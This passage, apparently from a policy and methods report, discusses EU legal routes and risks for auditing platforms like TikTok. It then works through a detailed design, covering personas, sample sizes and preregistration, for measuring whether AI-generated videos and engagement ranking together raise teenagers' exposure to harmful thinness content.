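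The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine, partly because the DSA has no category for AI platforms, as Bruns notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers can now use Article 40 to request data about ChatGPT, but it is uncertain whether this includes data about prompts unrelated to search.

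### Who can demand records from both sides

The Commission is in the best position to audit both systems, because it enforces the DSA against very large platforms and the AI Act against suppliers of general-purpose models. It can request information from companies and require platforms to explain their algorithms. It obtained internal documents from TikTok for its case on the For You feed. It could ask a generator's supplier for records of what people made and a platform for records of what people saw, but neither law requires the companies to keep those records in a form that lets the two be linked.

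Vetted researchers have less power. Under Article 40(4), they can request data that a designated platform holds, which might include prompts if the platform runs its own generator. For Vibes, their access could depend on whether the feed counts as part of Facebook or Instagram or as a separate service. If another company runs the generator, researchers need its cooperation, because the AI Act gives them no comparable right to request data.

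Very large platforms must also pay for independent audits and cooperate with the firms they hire. These firms could examine a platform's generator and recommender together, but Bekavac and Palmieri write that most have checked only procedures. After X received the only critical report in the first round, it hired a different auditor.

Under EU data protection law, a person can request their prompts from a generator's supplier and their watch history from a platform, then donate both to researchers. The researchers could then see whether someone who watches many clips of thin bodies starts to make similar ones. This would help them study adaptation on a feed such as Vibes, where many viewers may also be creators. They would learn little about most clips, because the person who watches a clip is rarely the person who wrote its prompt.

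### Legal risks for auditors

Auditors who can't get records from a company usually have to collect their own data, which can break the company's terms of service because many platforms forbid scraping and fake accounts. Some courts have sided with auditors who broke such terms, but Harpenau and colleagues point out that the law remains unsettled. Researchers who sign a contract to use an official API may face additional liability if they also scrape. Bekavac and Mayer needed both the API and scraping, because using only an API can't show what it omits.

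Auditors in the United States also worried about being prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could have argued that breaking a website's terms removes that authorisation. Christian Sandvig, who had led the 2014 paper on audit designs, and several others challenged the law because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, DC concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case as moot. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that it does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access.

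These rulings reduce the risk of prosecution but do not stop a platform from blocking accounts or suing for breach of contract. Marsh and Seiling describe X as especially aggressive in suing researchers and say Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

Eligible researchers have more protection in the EU. In its decision on X, the Commission found that a contractual ban on independent access to public data directly contradicts Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. Researchers don't have to ask for permission first, although X may block them until they show that they qualify. Bekavac and Palmieri stress that X's new commitment removes a prohibition but doesn't grant a right. Access therefore depends largely on whether X keeps using technical measures against scrapers.

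The decision concerns reading public data, which leaves some uncertainty about sock puppets. An account that only scrolls through public posts is close to a scraper, but one that gives a false age, likes posts, follows people and publishes generated videos also changes the platform. An auditor who runs the second kind of account should get legal advice before relying on paragraph 12.

### Privacy and security

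Platforms have good reasons to protect some of these records. A list of the clips someone paused on could reveal an eating disorder, a pregnancy or their sexuality, even if the list has no name on it. Prompts can reveal just as much. The EDPB warns that recommenders can infer and combine sensitive personal data. The records could also expose people if a research team lost control of them.

Some gaps in research APIs also protect people. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. A woman who gets a fake sexual image of herself taken down would not want copies to survive in research archives. But deleting them also destroys evidence that the platform showed the image. A better compromise would let researchers keep the post's category, date and view count while deleting the image and anything that identifies her.

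Privacy is a weaker reason for restricting auditors' access to posts that a platform already recommends to strangers. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, so it can hardly have been too sensitive to share with vetted researchers. Their argument doesn't extend to private viewing histories.

Giving auditors access also raises security concerns. Published ranking weights would help spammers as well as auditors, and a list of prompts that defeat a generator's filters would help people make abusive images. Research accounts also look much like the fake accounts that platforms try to remove. The Commission keeps its own tests of TikTok secret for a similar reason, and it presumes that evidence from its DSA cases should stay undisclosed, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

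A joint audit can avoid much of this conflict because the interaction contrast needs only four harm rates. A platform with its own generator could match prompts to views on its servers and release the totals for each condition without releasing any viewing histories. Outsiders would have to trust the platform's calculation unless it was independently checked. A regulator or vetted researcher could inspect the matching program and rerun it on a random sample inside the platform's secure environment. The auditor could also run a few test accounts and check that the clips shown to them appear in the platform's records.

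## A worked design for measuring a harm of the combination

The interaction contrast needs harm rates for human-made and generated content, each on a baseline feed and on an engagement-ranked feed. None of the earlier studies measured all four:

| Study | What it observed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues; Hosseinmardi and colleagues (YouTube) | A ranked feed, presumably of mostly human-made videos | A baseline feed and generated videos |
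| Mosnar, Baumann, Pecher and their colleagues (TikTok) | A ranked feed, with human-made and generated videos counted together | A baseline feed and a separate harm rate for each kind of video |
| Morosini and colleagues (X) | Ranked and chronological feeds, with all posts counted together | Separate rates, and a baseline feed with the same pool of posts |
| Kapwing (TikTok and YouTube) | The generated share of a ranked feed | A measure of harm and a baseline feed |
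| Ekō (Sora) | Generated videos on a ranked feed | Human-made videos, a baseline feed and the number of clips seen |
| CCDH (Grok) | Generated images as posted | Any record of what feeds showed |
| El and Zou (laboratory) | Generated messages before and after training | Human-made messages and a feed |

An audit of TikTok could fill these gaps. Suppose auditors want to know whether the combination of AI-generated videos and TikTok's ranking exposes teenagers to more videos that promote extreme thinness. TikTok's feed mixes human-made and AI-generated videos, so the auditors would compare the usual mix with a feed that has no AI-generated videos.

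### Choosing the harm and the graders

The auditors need a harm that graders can recognise in a single video. They could count a video as harmful if it presents extreme thinness or severe food restriction as desirable. Asking teenagers what upset them would be a poor substitute for grading the videos. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the short-video apps Douyin and Kwai, found that many respondents' discomfort did not match their exposure to harmful content.

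People can't grade every video, because even 100 accounts that each see 1,000 videos would give them 100,000 to grade. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify TikTok videos from their descriptions and transcripts. The model was about 81% accurate at separating mental health videos from others, but it tended to label videos from an eating disorder hashtag as mental health. Descriptions and transcripts would also reveal little about a clip of a thin body set to music, so this audit needs a model that analyses the picture.

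Suppose such a model catches 90% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 6 videos in every 1,000 are harmful, it would flag about 540 harmful videos and 990 harmless ones in every 100,000. Human graders would have to check all the flagged videos, without knowing which condition each came from. A separate team should record whether each video is AI-made, so that a grader's dislike of AI doesn't affect the harm rating.

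### Personas and a behaviour rule

The personas could be girls and boys aged 13 to 17 who are interested in fitness or food. Using personas interested in fitness would test whether the feed moves from exercise to starvation diets that the user never searched for. Personas who searched for extreme diets would mainly show what TikTok gives people who ask for them.

Le and colleagues had their accounts like a video if the classifier's score was above 0.5 and skip it otherwise. Watch time seems to matter most on TikTok, so the accounts in this audit would watch every fitness or food video to the end and like nothing. They would swipe past other videos after a random 0.2 to 2 seconds, as the test accounts did in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). That study ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones, which avoids the website's apparent failure to record likes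 and follows.

The auditors could also test whether TikTok treats teenagers differently from adults by pairing each teenage account with an adult account that has the same interests. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Mosnar et al., 2026) used such pairs to study advertising on TikTok. The example leaves out this pairing because it would double the number of accounts.

### Creating the conditions from outside

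Auditors can give test accounts a baseline feed by switching on the non-profiled option that the DSA requires. In a complaint about Meta, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) takes this requirement to mean that a user's online behaviour must not determine which posts appear or in what order.

Other people's behaviour can still affect what a non-profiled feed shows. When TikTok announced its version, Tubefilter (2023) reported that the feed would mix videos popular in the user's area with videos from accounts the user follows. A test account that follows nobody would presumably see mostly local hits. Comparing that feed with the ordinary one could therefore miss harm from ranking by popularity, which Sora also does.

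In the first example of the contrast, if popularity raised the rate for generated content on the baseline feed from 3 to 9 harmful items per 1,000, the contrast would fall from 10 to 4 (15 − 9 − 4 + 2).

The non-profiled option can also be hard to reach. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that YouTube makes it "counter-intuitive and difficult to access". Auditors should check at the start of every session that the setting is still on. They can't assume that the official DSA audits have tested the setting well. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which reviewed such audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, criticises them for using methods designed for static systems.

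To get a feed without generated videos, a persona can reject every one it sees. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with cooking videos, using two accounts for each behaviour:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The accounts also had to keep rejecting the videos. In all five later runs on cooking, an account that had skipped such videos and then resumed watching them received significantly more of them than an account that kept skipping.

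TikTok may not respond as well when a persona rejects AI-made videos, because those videos don't share a topic. When an account run by Le and colleagues liked sad videos on any subject, it received about as many sad videos as a control account that skipped everything. An account that liked pet videos received about three times as many pet videos as the control. Each test used only one account, but the results suggest that TikTok's feed adapts to topics more easily than to other qualities of videos.

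TikTok's own control for AI-generated content might work better, but according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), it adjusts how much of this content people see rather than removing it.

If a persona could only halve the generated share of its feed, and harm fell in proportion, a contrast of 10 would be measured as 5. The auditors could leave the remaining generated videos out of the harm rate, although those videos may have influenced later recommendations. They would have to do this on the non-profiled feed anyway, because that feed should ignore a persona's rejections.

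Rejecting videos also changes the account's behaviour. A persona that rejects AI-made fitness clips may receive fewer fitness clips of any kind. To balance this, the personas that keep generated videos could reject the same number of randomly chosen videos on the same topics.

### Creating the conditions in the browser

A browser extension can remove generated videos from real users' feeds more directly. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) recommends recording what users see in place of any hidden content, because the replacement could also affect them.

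An extension can't easily create a baseline feed, because it can reorder only the videos the platform has already selected. Suppose TikTok sends someone 1,000 videos, of which 15 are harmful. A person who watches them all will see those 15 in any order, so ranking would appear to have no effect. A better design would ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to switch on the non-profiled feed, and hide generated videos for half of each group, although the popularity problem would remain.

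Many participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension made by Stray and colleagues, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. All the participants were adults. An experiment with teenagers would usually need their parents' consent and would miss what they watch on their phones. But it would only remove videos from their feeds, which is much easier to justify than adding harmful ones.

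### Creating the conditions inside the platform

TikTok could create all four conditions by random assignment. It would give some users a pool of videos that includes generated ones and others a pool that doesn't, then order each user's pool by either predicted engagement or upload time. The pool would stay the same when the ranking changed, which neither a settings change nor a browser extension can guarantee.

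Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has cooperated with outside researchers in a similar way. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users. The company built the filter and supplied the data, but reviewed the manuscript only to check the description of the platform and protect confidential information.

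As in other experiments run by a platform, the company decides whether this one happens, and generated videos could indirectly affect all four groups if the groups share a recommender. The company can remove only the generated videos it recognises, so if it missed half, many would remain in the groups meant to have none.

The rest of the example uses test accounts from outside. They don't need TikTok's cooperation, and no real teenager has to watch the videos.

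### How long to run the accounts

The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*. At that pace, an account would see 1,260 videos in two weeks. The auditors could let the feed adapt during the first 260 and measure harm in the other 1,000. Kaplan and colleagues saw a large change within 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for accounts that had watched 25 of them from a search and then kept watching them, compared with 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

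Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to start several accounts from the same point. They recorded the viewing data that one account's app sent to TikTok, then sent matching data from new accounts. TikTok personalised the new feeds as if those accounts had watched the same videos. Auditors could run each persona once for 260 videos and assign its clones to the four conditions, so that the groups would not differ by chance at the start.

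Cloning requires auditors to imitate the app's security checks, so they should get legal advice first. The clones also share any accident in the original account's history, such as an early run of dieting videos, so ten clones of one account provide less information than ten accounts with separate histories.

### How many accounts to run

The harm rate will vary from account to account even within one condition. Suppose the standard deviation between accounts is 10 harmful videos per 1,000, and the auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 10 at the usual 5% significance level. The number of accounts they need is:

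accounts per condition = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ contrast)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives 31.4, so the auditors need 32 accounts per condition, or 128 in all. For a simple difference between two groups, the first number in the formula is 2 instead of 4:

| What the auditors want to detect | Accounts per group | Accounts in all |
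|---|---|---|
| A difference of 10 between two groups | 16 | 32 |
| A contrast of 10 | 32 | 128 |
| A contrast of 5 | 126 | 504 |

The contrast needs four times as many accounts as the simple difference. It combines four uncertain averages instead of two, so there are twice as many groups, and each group must be twice as large to reach the same precision.

Halving the contrast also quadruples the number of accounts needed, because random error shrinks only with the square root of that number. This matters if personas can remove only half of the generated videos, which would halve the contrast.

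The standard deviation is a guess until the auditors run a pilot, and it will probably differ between conditions. For example, it might be 3 with neither component, 4 with generated videos alone, 6 with ranking alone and 18 with both. With equal groups, these values give about the same precision as a standard deviation of 10 in every condition. The auditors could instead use 8, 10, 16 and 46 accounts in those conditions. With these 80 accounts, they would estimate the contrast as precisely as with 128 divided equally. But groups as small as 8 are risky if TikTok bans some of the accounts.

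Measuring each account's harm rate over 200 videos instead of 1,000 would make the rate noisier, but would raise the number of accounts needed only from 32 to about 39 per condition. The main reason to have each account watch more videos is to give the feed time to adapt.

### Why shared personas raise the number

The calculation treats all 128 accounts as independent, but several will share a persona. If every persona appears equally often in all four conditions, a persona that generally sees more harm raises all four rates without changing the contrast. But the contrast may differ between personas. For example, generated videos and ranking might interact strongly for a girl interested in fitness and hardly at all for a boy interested in baking.

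Suppose the contrast has a standard deviation of 8 between personas. With eight personas and four accounts per persona in each condition, the chance of detecting an average contrast of 10 falls from 80% to about 60%. There are two ways to restore it:

| Personas | Accounts per persona in each condition | Accounts in all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 352 |
| 13 | 4 | 208 |

Adding personas is more efficient because extra accounts for the same eight personas provide no information about how other teenagers' feeds would behave. Both totals are slightly too low because estimates from so few personas need a wider margin of error.

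The auditors should also expect to lose accounts. At the rate that Morosini and colleagues lost them on X, the auditors would have to create about 280 accounts to end up with 208.

### Accounts that affect each other

The test accounts could affect one another's feeds. If a new dieting clip has 300 plays and 60 of them come from test accounts that watched to the end, those plays may raise the clip's ranking and lead TikTok to show it to the other test accounts. The auditors could rerun the analysis without any video that got more than 1% of its plays from test accounts. If the contrast changed substantially, the audit may have caused part of the effect.

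The auditors can't remove the ranked feed's influence on creators. The baseline feed draws on the same uploads as the ranked feed, and people made many of those uploads with the ranked feed in mind. If creators have learned from the ranking to make more extreme clips, some of the resulting harm will appear on the baseline feed too, and the contrast will be too small. Stray and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their experiment, which could measure how people respond to a different feed but not how creators would respond if everyone's feed changed.

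Assigning whole countries to different feeds would capture creators' responses, but only TikTok could make those assignments. A few countries would also give very few independent units to compare.

### When the feed or the generator changes

During the audit, TikTok may change its recommender, especially while it responds to the European Commission's findings, and a new video generator could become popular. The accounts in all four conditions therefore have to run at the same time. If the auditors start them in batches, each batch needs an equal number of accounts from every condition.

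If a news event adds two harmful videos per 1,000 in every condition, the contrast between conditions doesn't change. A new ranking rule, however, would affect only some conditions. If TikTok introduced one on day 8 of the measurement period, the final figure would be an average for two different systems. The auditors should report the periods before and after the change separately, although each would have a wider margin of error. They could also keep a few accounts running after the two weeks, in case a change comes just as the audit ends.

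### Measuring repetition

A count of harmful videos would miss many of the videos in an evening like the one described at the start, so the auditors should also label milder body-image videos and record how many each account sees per day. They could then report the share of days on which such videos make up more than 30 of the 90. Clinicians should help choose the threshold, because there is no established number at which repetition becomes harmful.

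Limiting test accounts to 90 videos a day also hides any effect on how long people watch. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender work together to keep rewarding users with new content. Suppose 10% of a teenager's feed consists of body-image videos, and adding generated videos leads the teenager to watch 150 videos a day instead of 90. The number of body-image videos rises from 9 to 15, although their share stays the same. Test accounts that stop at 90 videos would not show this increase.

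Only a study of real people can measure viewing time or harm to well-being. An experiment with a browser extension could track both among adults. Stray and colleagues put a survey question in participants' feeds each week and note that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Skipping this step is risky because, in the Nextdoor trials, the filter changed how many offensive posts people saw but had no detectable effect on their behaviour.

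### Posting generated videos to measure their reach

Auditors would learn more about the ranking if they posted videos themselves. They could upload pairs of similar clips, one filmed and one generated, and compare how many people TikTok showed each one to. They would know which clips were generated and control how many of each kind they posted.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers post, reply or advertise on live platforms, often without telling the platform or its users. People behave naturally when they don't know they are being studied, but they also can't consent, and researchers may be unable to explain the experiment to them afterwards.

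Such an experiment caused a dispute on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. According to *Outer Limits* (2026), the forum's moderators reported that researchers had posted undisclosed AI-generated comments without consulting the community. Morosini and colleagues, whose agents never wrote posts, avoided this problem. They say that letting agents post would require much more careful ethical review.

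The recommender makes the risk harder to judge in advance, because TikTok could show a video to 500,000 people when the auditor expected 500. Auditors should not post videos that promote starvation, because they could not limit who saw them or reliably undo the harm. Deleting a video does not help people who have already watched it.

Posting pairs of harmless cooking clips is easier to defend, provided an ethics board approves the plan and the auditors label the generated clips as AI-made, as TikTok requires for realistic AI content. The result would apply only to harmless, labelled videos, and TikTok or its users might treat unlabelled ones differently.

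Auditors could also use a browser extension to add videos, with working like and share buttons, to the feeds of consenting adults. This can show how people react to a particular video, but it can't measure reach, because the auditors, not TikTok, decide who sees it.

### Registering the analysis in advance

The auditors should publish their analysis plan before they see any results, because without one they could choose among defensible analyses that give different answers. Ibrahim and Girmay analysed their data in 24 defensible ways, and 19 of these gave a statistically significant difference, but not always in the same direction. Their own plan, fixed before they ran any tests, specified one value per account.

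For the TikTok audit, the plan would set out:

- the definition of a harmful video and the rule for deciding that a video is AI-made
- the additive contrast in harmful videos per 1,000 as the main result, with the share of days above the repetition threshold as a second result
- one harm rate per account, one contrast per persona, and a margin of error based on the differences between personas
- the treatment of banned accounts, and a check of whether TikTok banned more of them in one condition
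- the response to a change in the feed or in a widely used generator
- the smallest contrast that would matter in practice

If the auditors also want to show that each component alone stays under a limit, the plan has to state that limit. Showing this could require more accounts. Suppose ranking alone gives 4 harmful videos per 1,000, with a margin of error of 2. The estimate is below a limit of 5, but the true rate could be as high as 6.

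### What would show no interaction

With 208 accounts and the assumptions above, the contrast would have a 95% margin of error of about 7. If the measured rates were 2, 3, 4 and 15, as in the first example, the contrast would be 10, with a range of 3 to 17. The auditors could conclude that there is an interaction, but not how large it is.

If the rates were instead 2, 3, 4 and 6, the contrast would be 1, with a range of −6 to 8. This is evidence against a contrast of 10 but not against one of 5. If 5 is the smallest contrast that would matter, the auditors should report the result as inconclusive. With four times as many personas and accounts, the same estimate would have a range of about −2.5 to 4.5, which would rule out a contrast of 5 in either direction.

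Even a narrow range around zero is convincing only if the audit could have found an effect. Ibrahim and Girmay's negative result on reach is more informative because the same accounts showed a clear difference in likes, shares and saves per view. The TikTok auditors could check whether fitness videos became more common on the ranked feed than on the baseline feed, and whether the personas that rejected generated videos received fewer of them. If either check failed, a contrast of zero might mean only that the auditors had not created the four conditions.

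In an analysis of 1,000 users from the second Nextdoor trial, the data on how many posts people viewed were about 13 times as likely if the filter had no effect as if it had one. But the same method favoured an effect on views of offensive posts by only about 1.5 to 1, although the full trial found a significant effect. Because the method barely detected this effect, it provides weaker evidence that other effects are absent.
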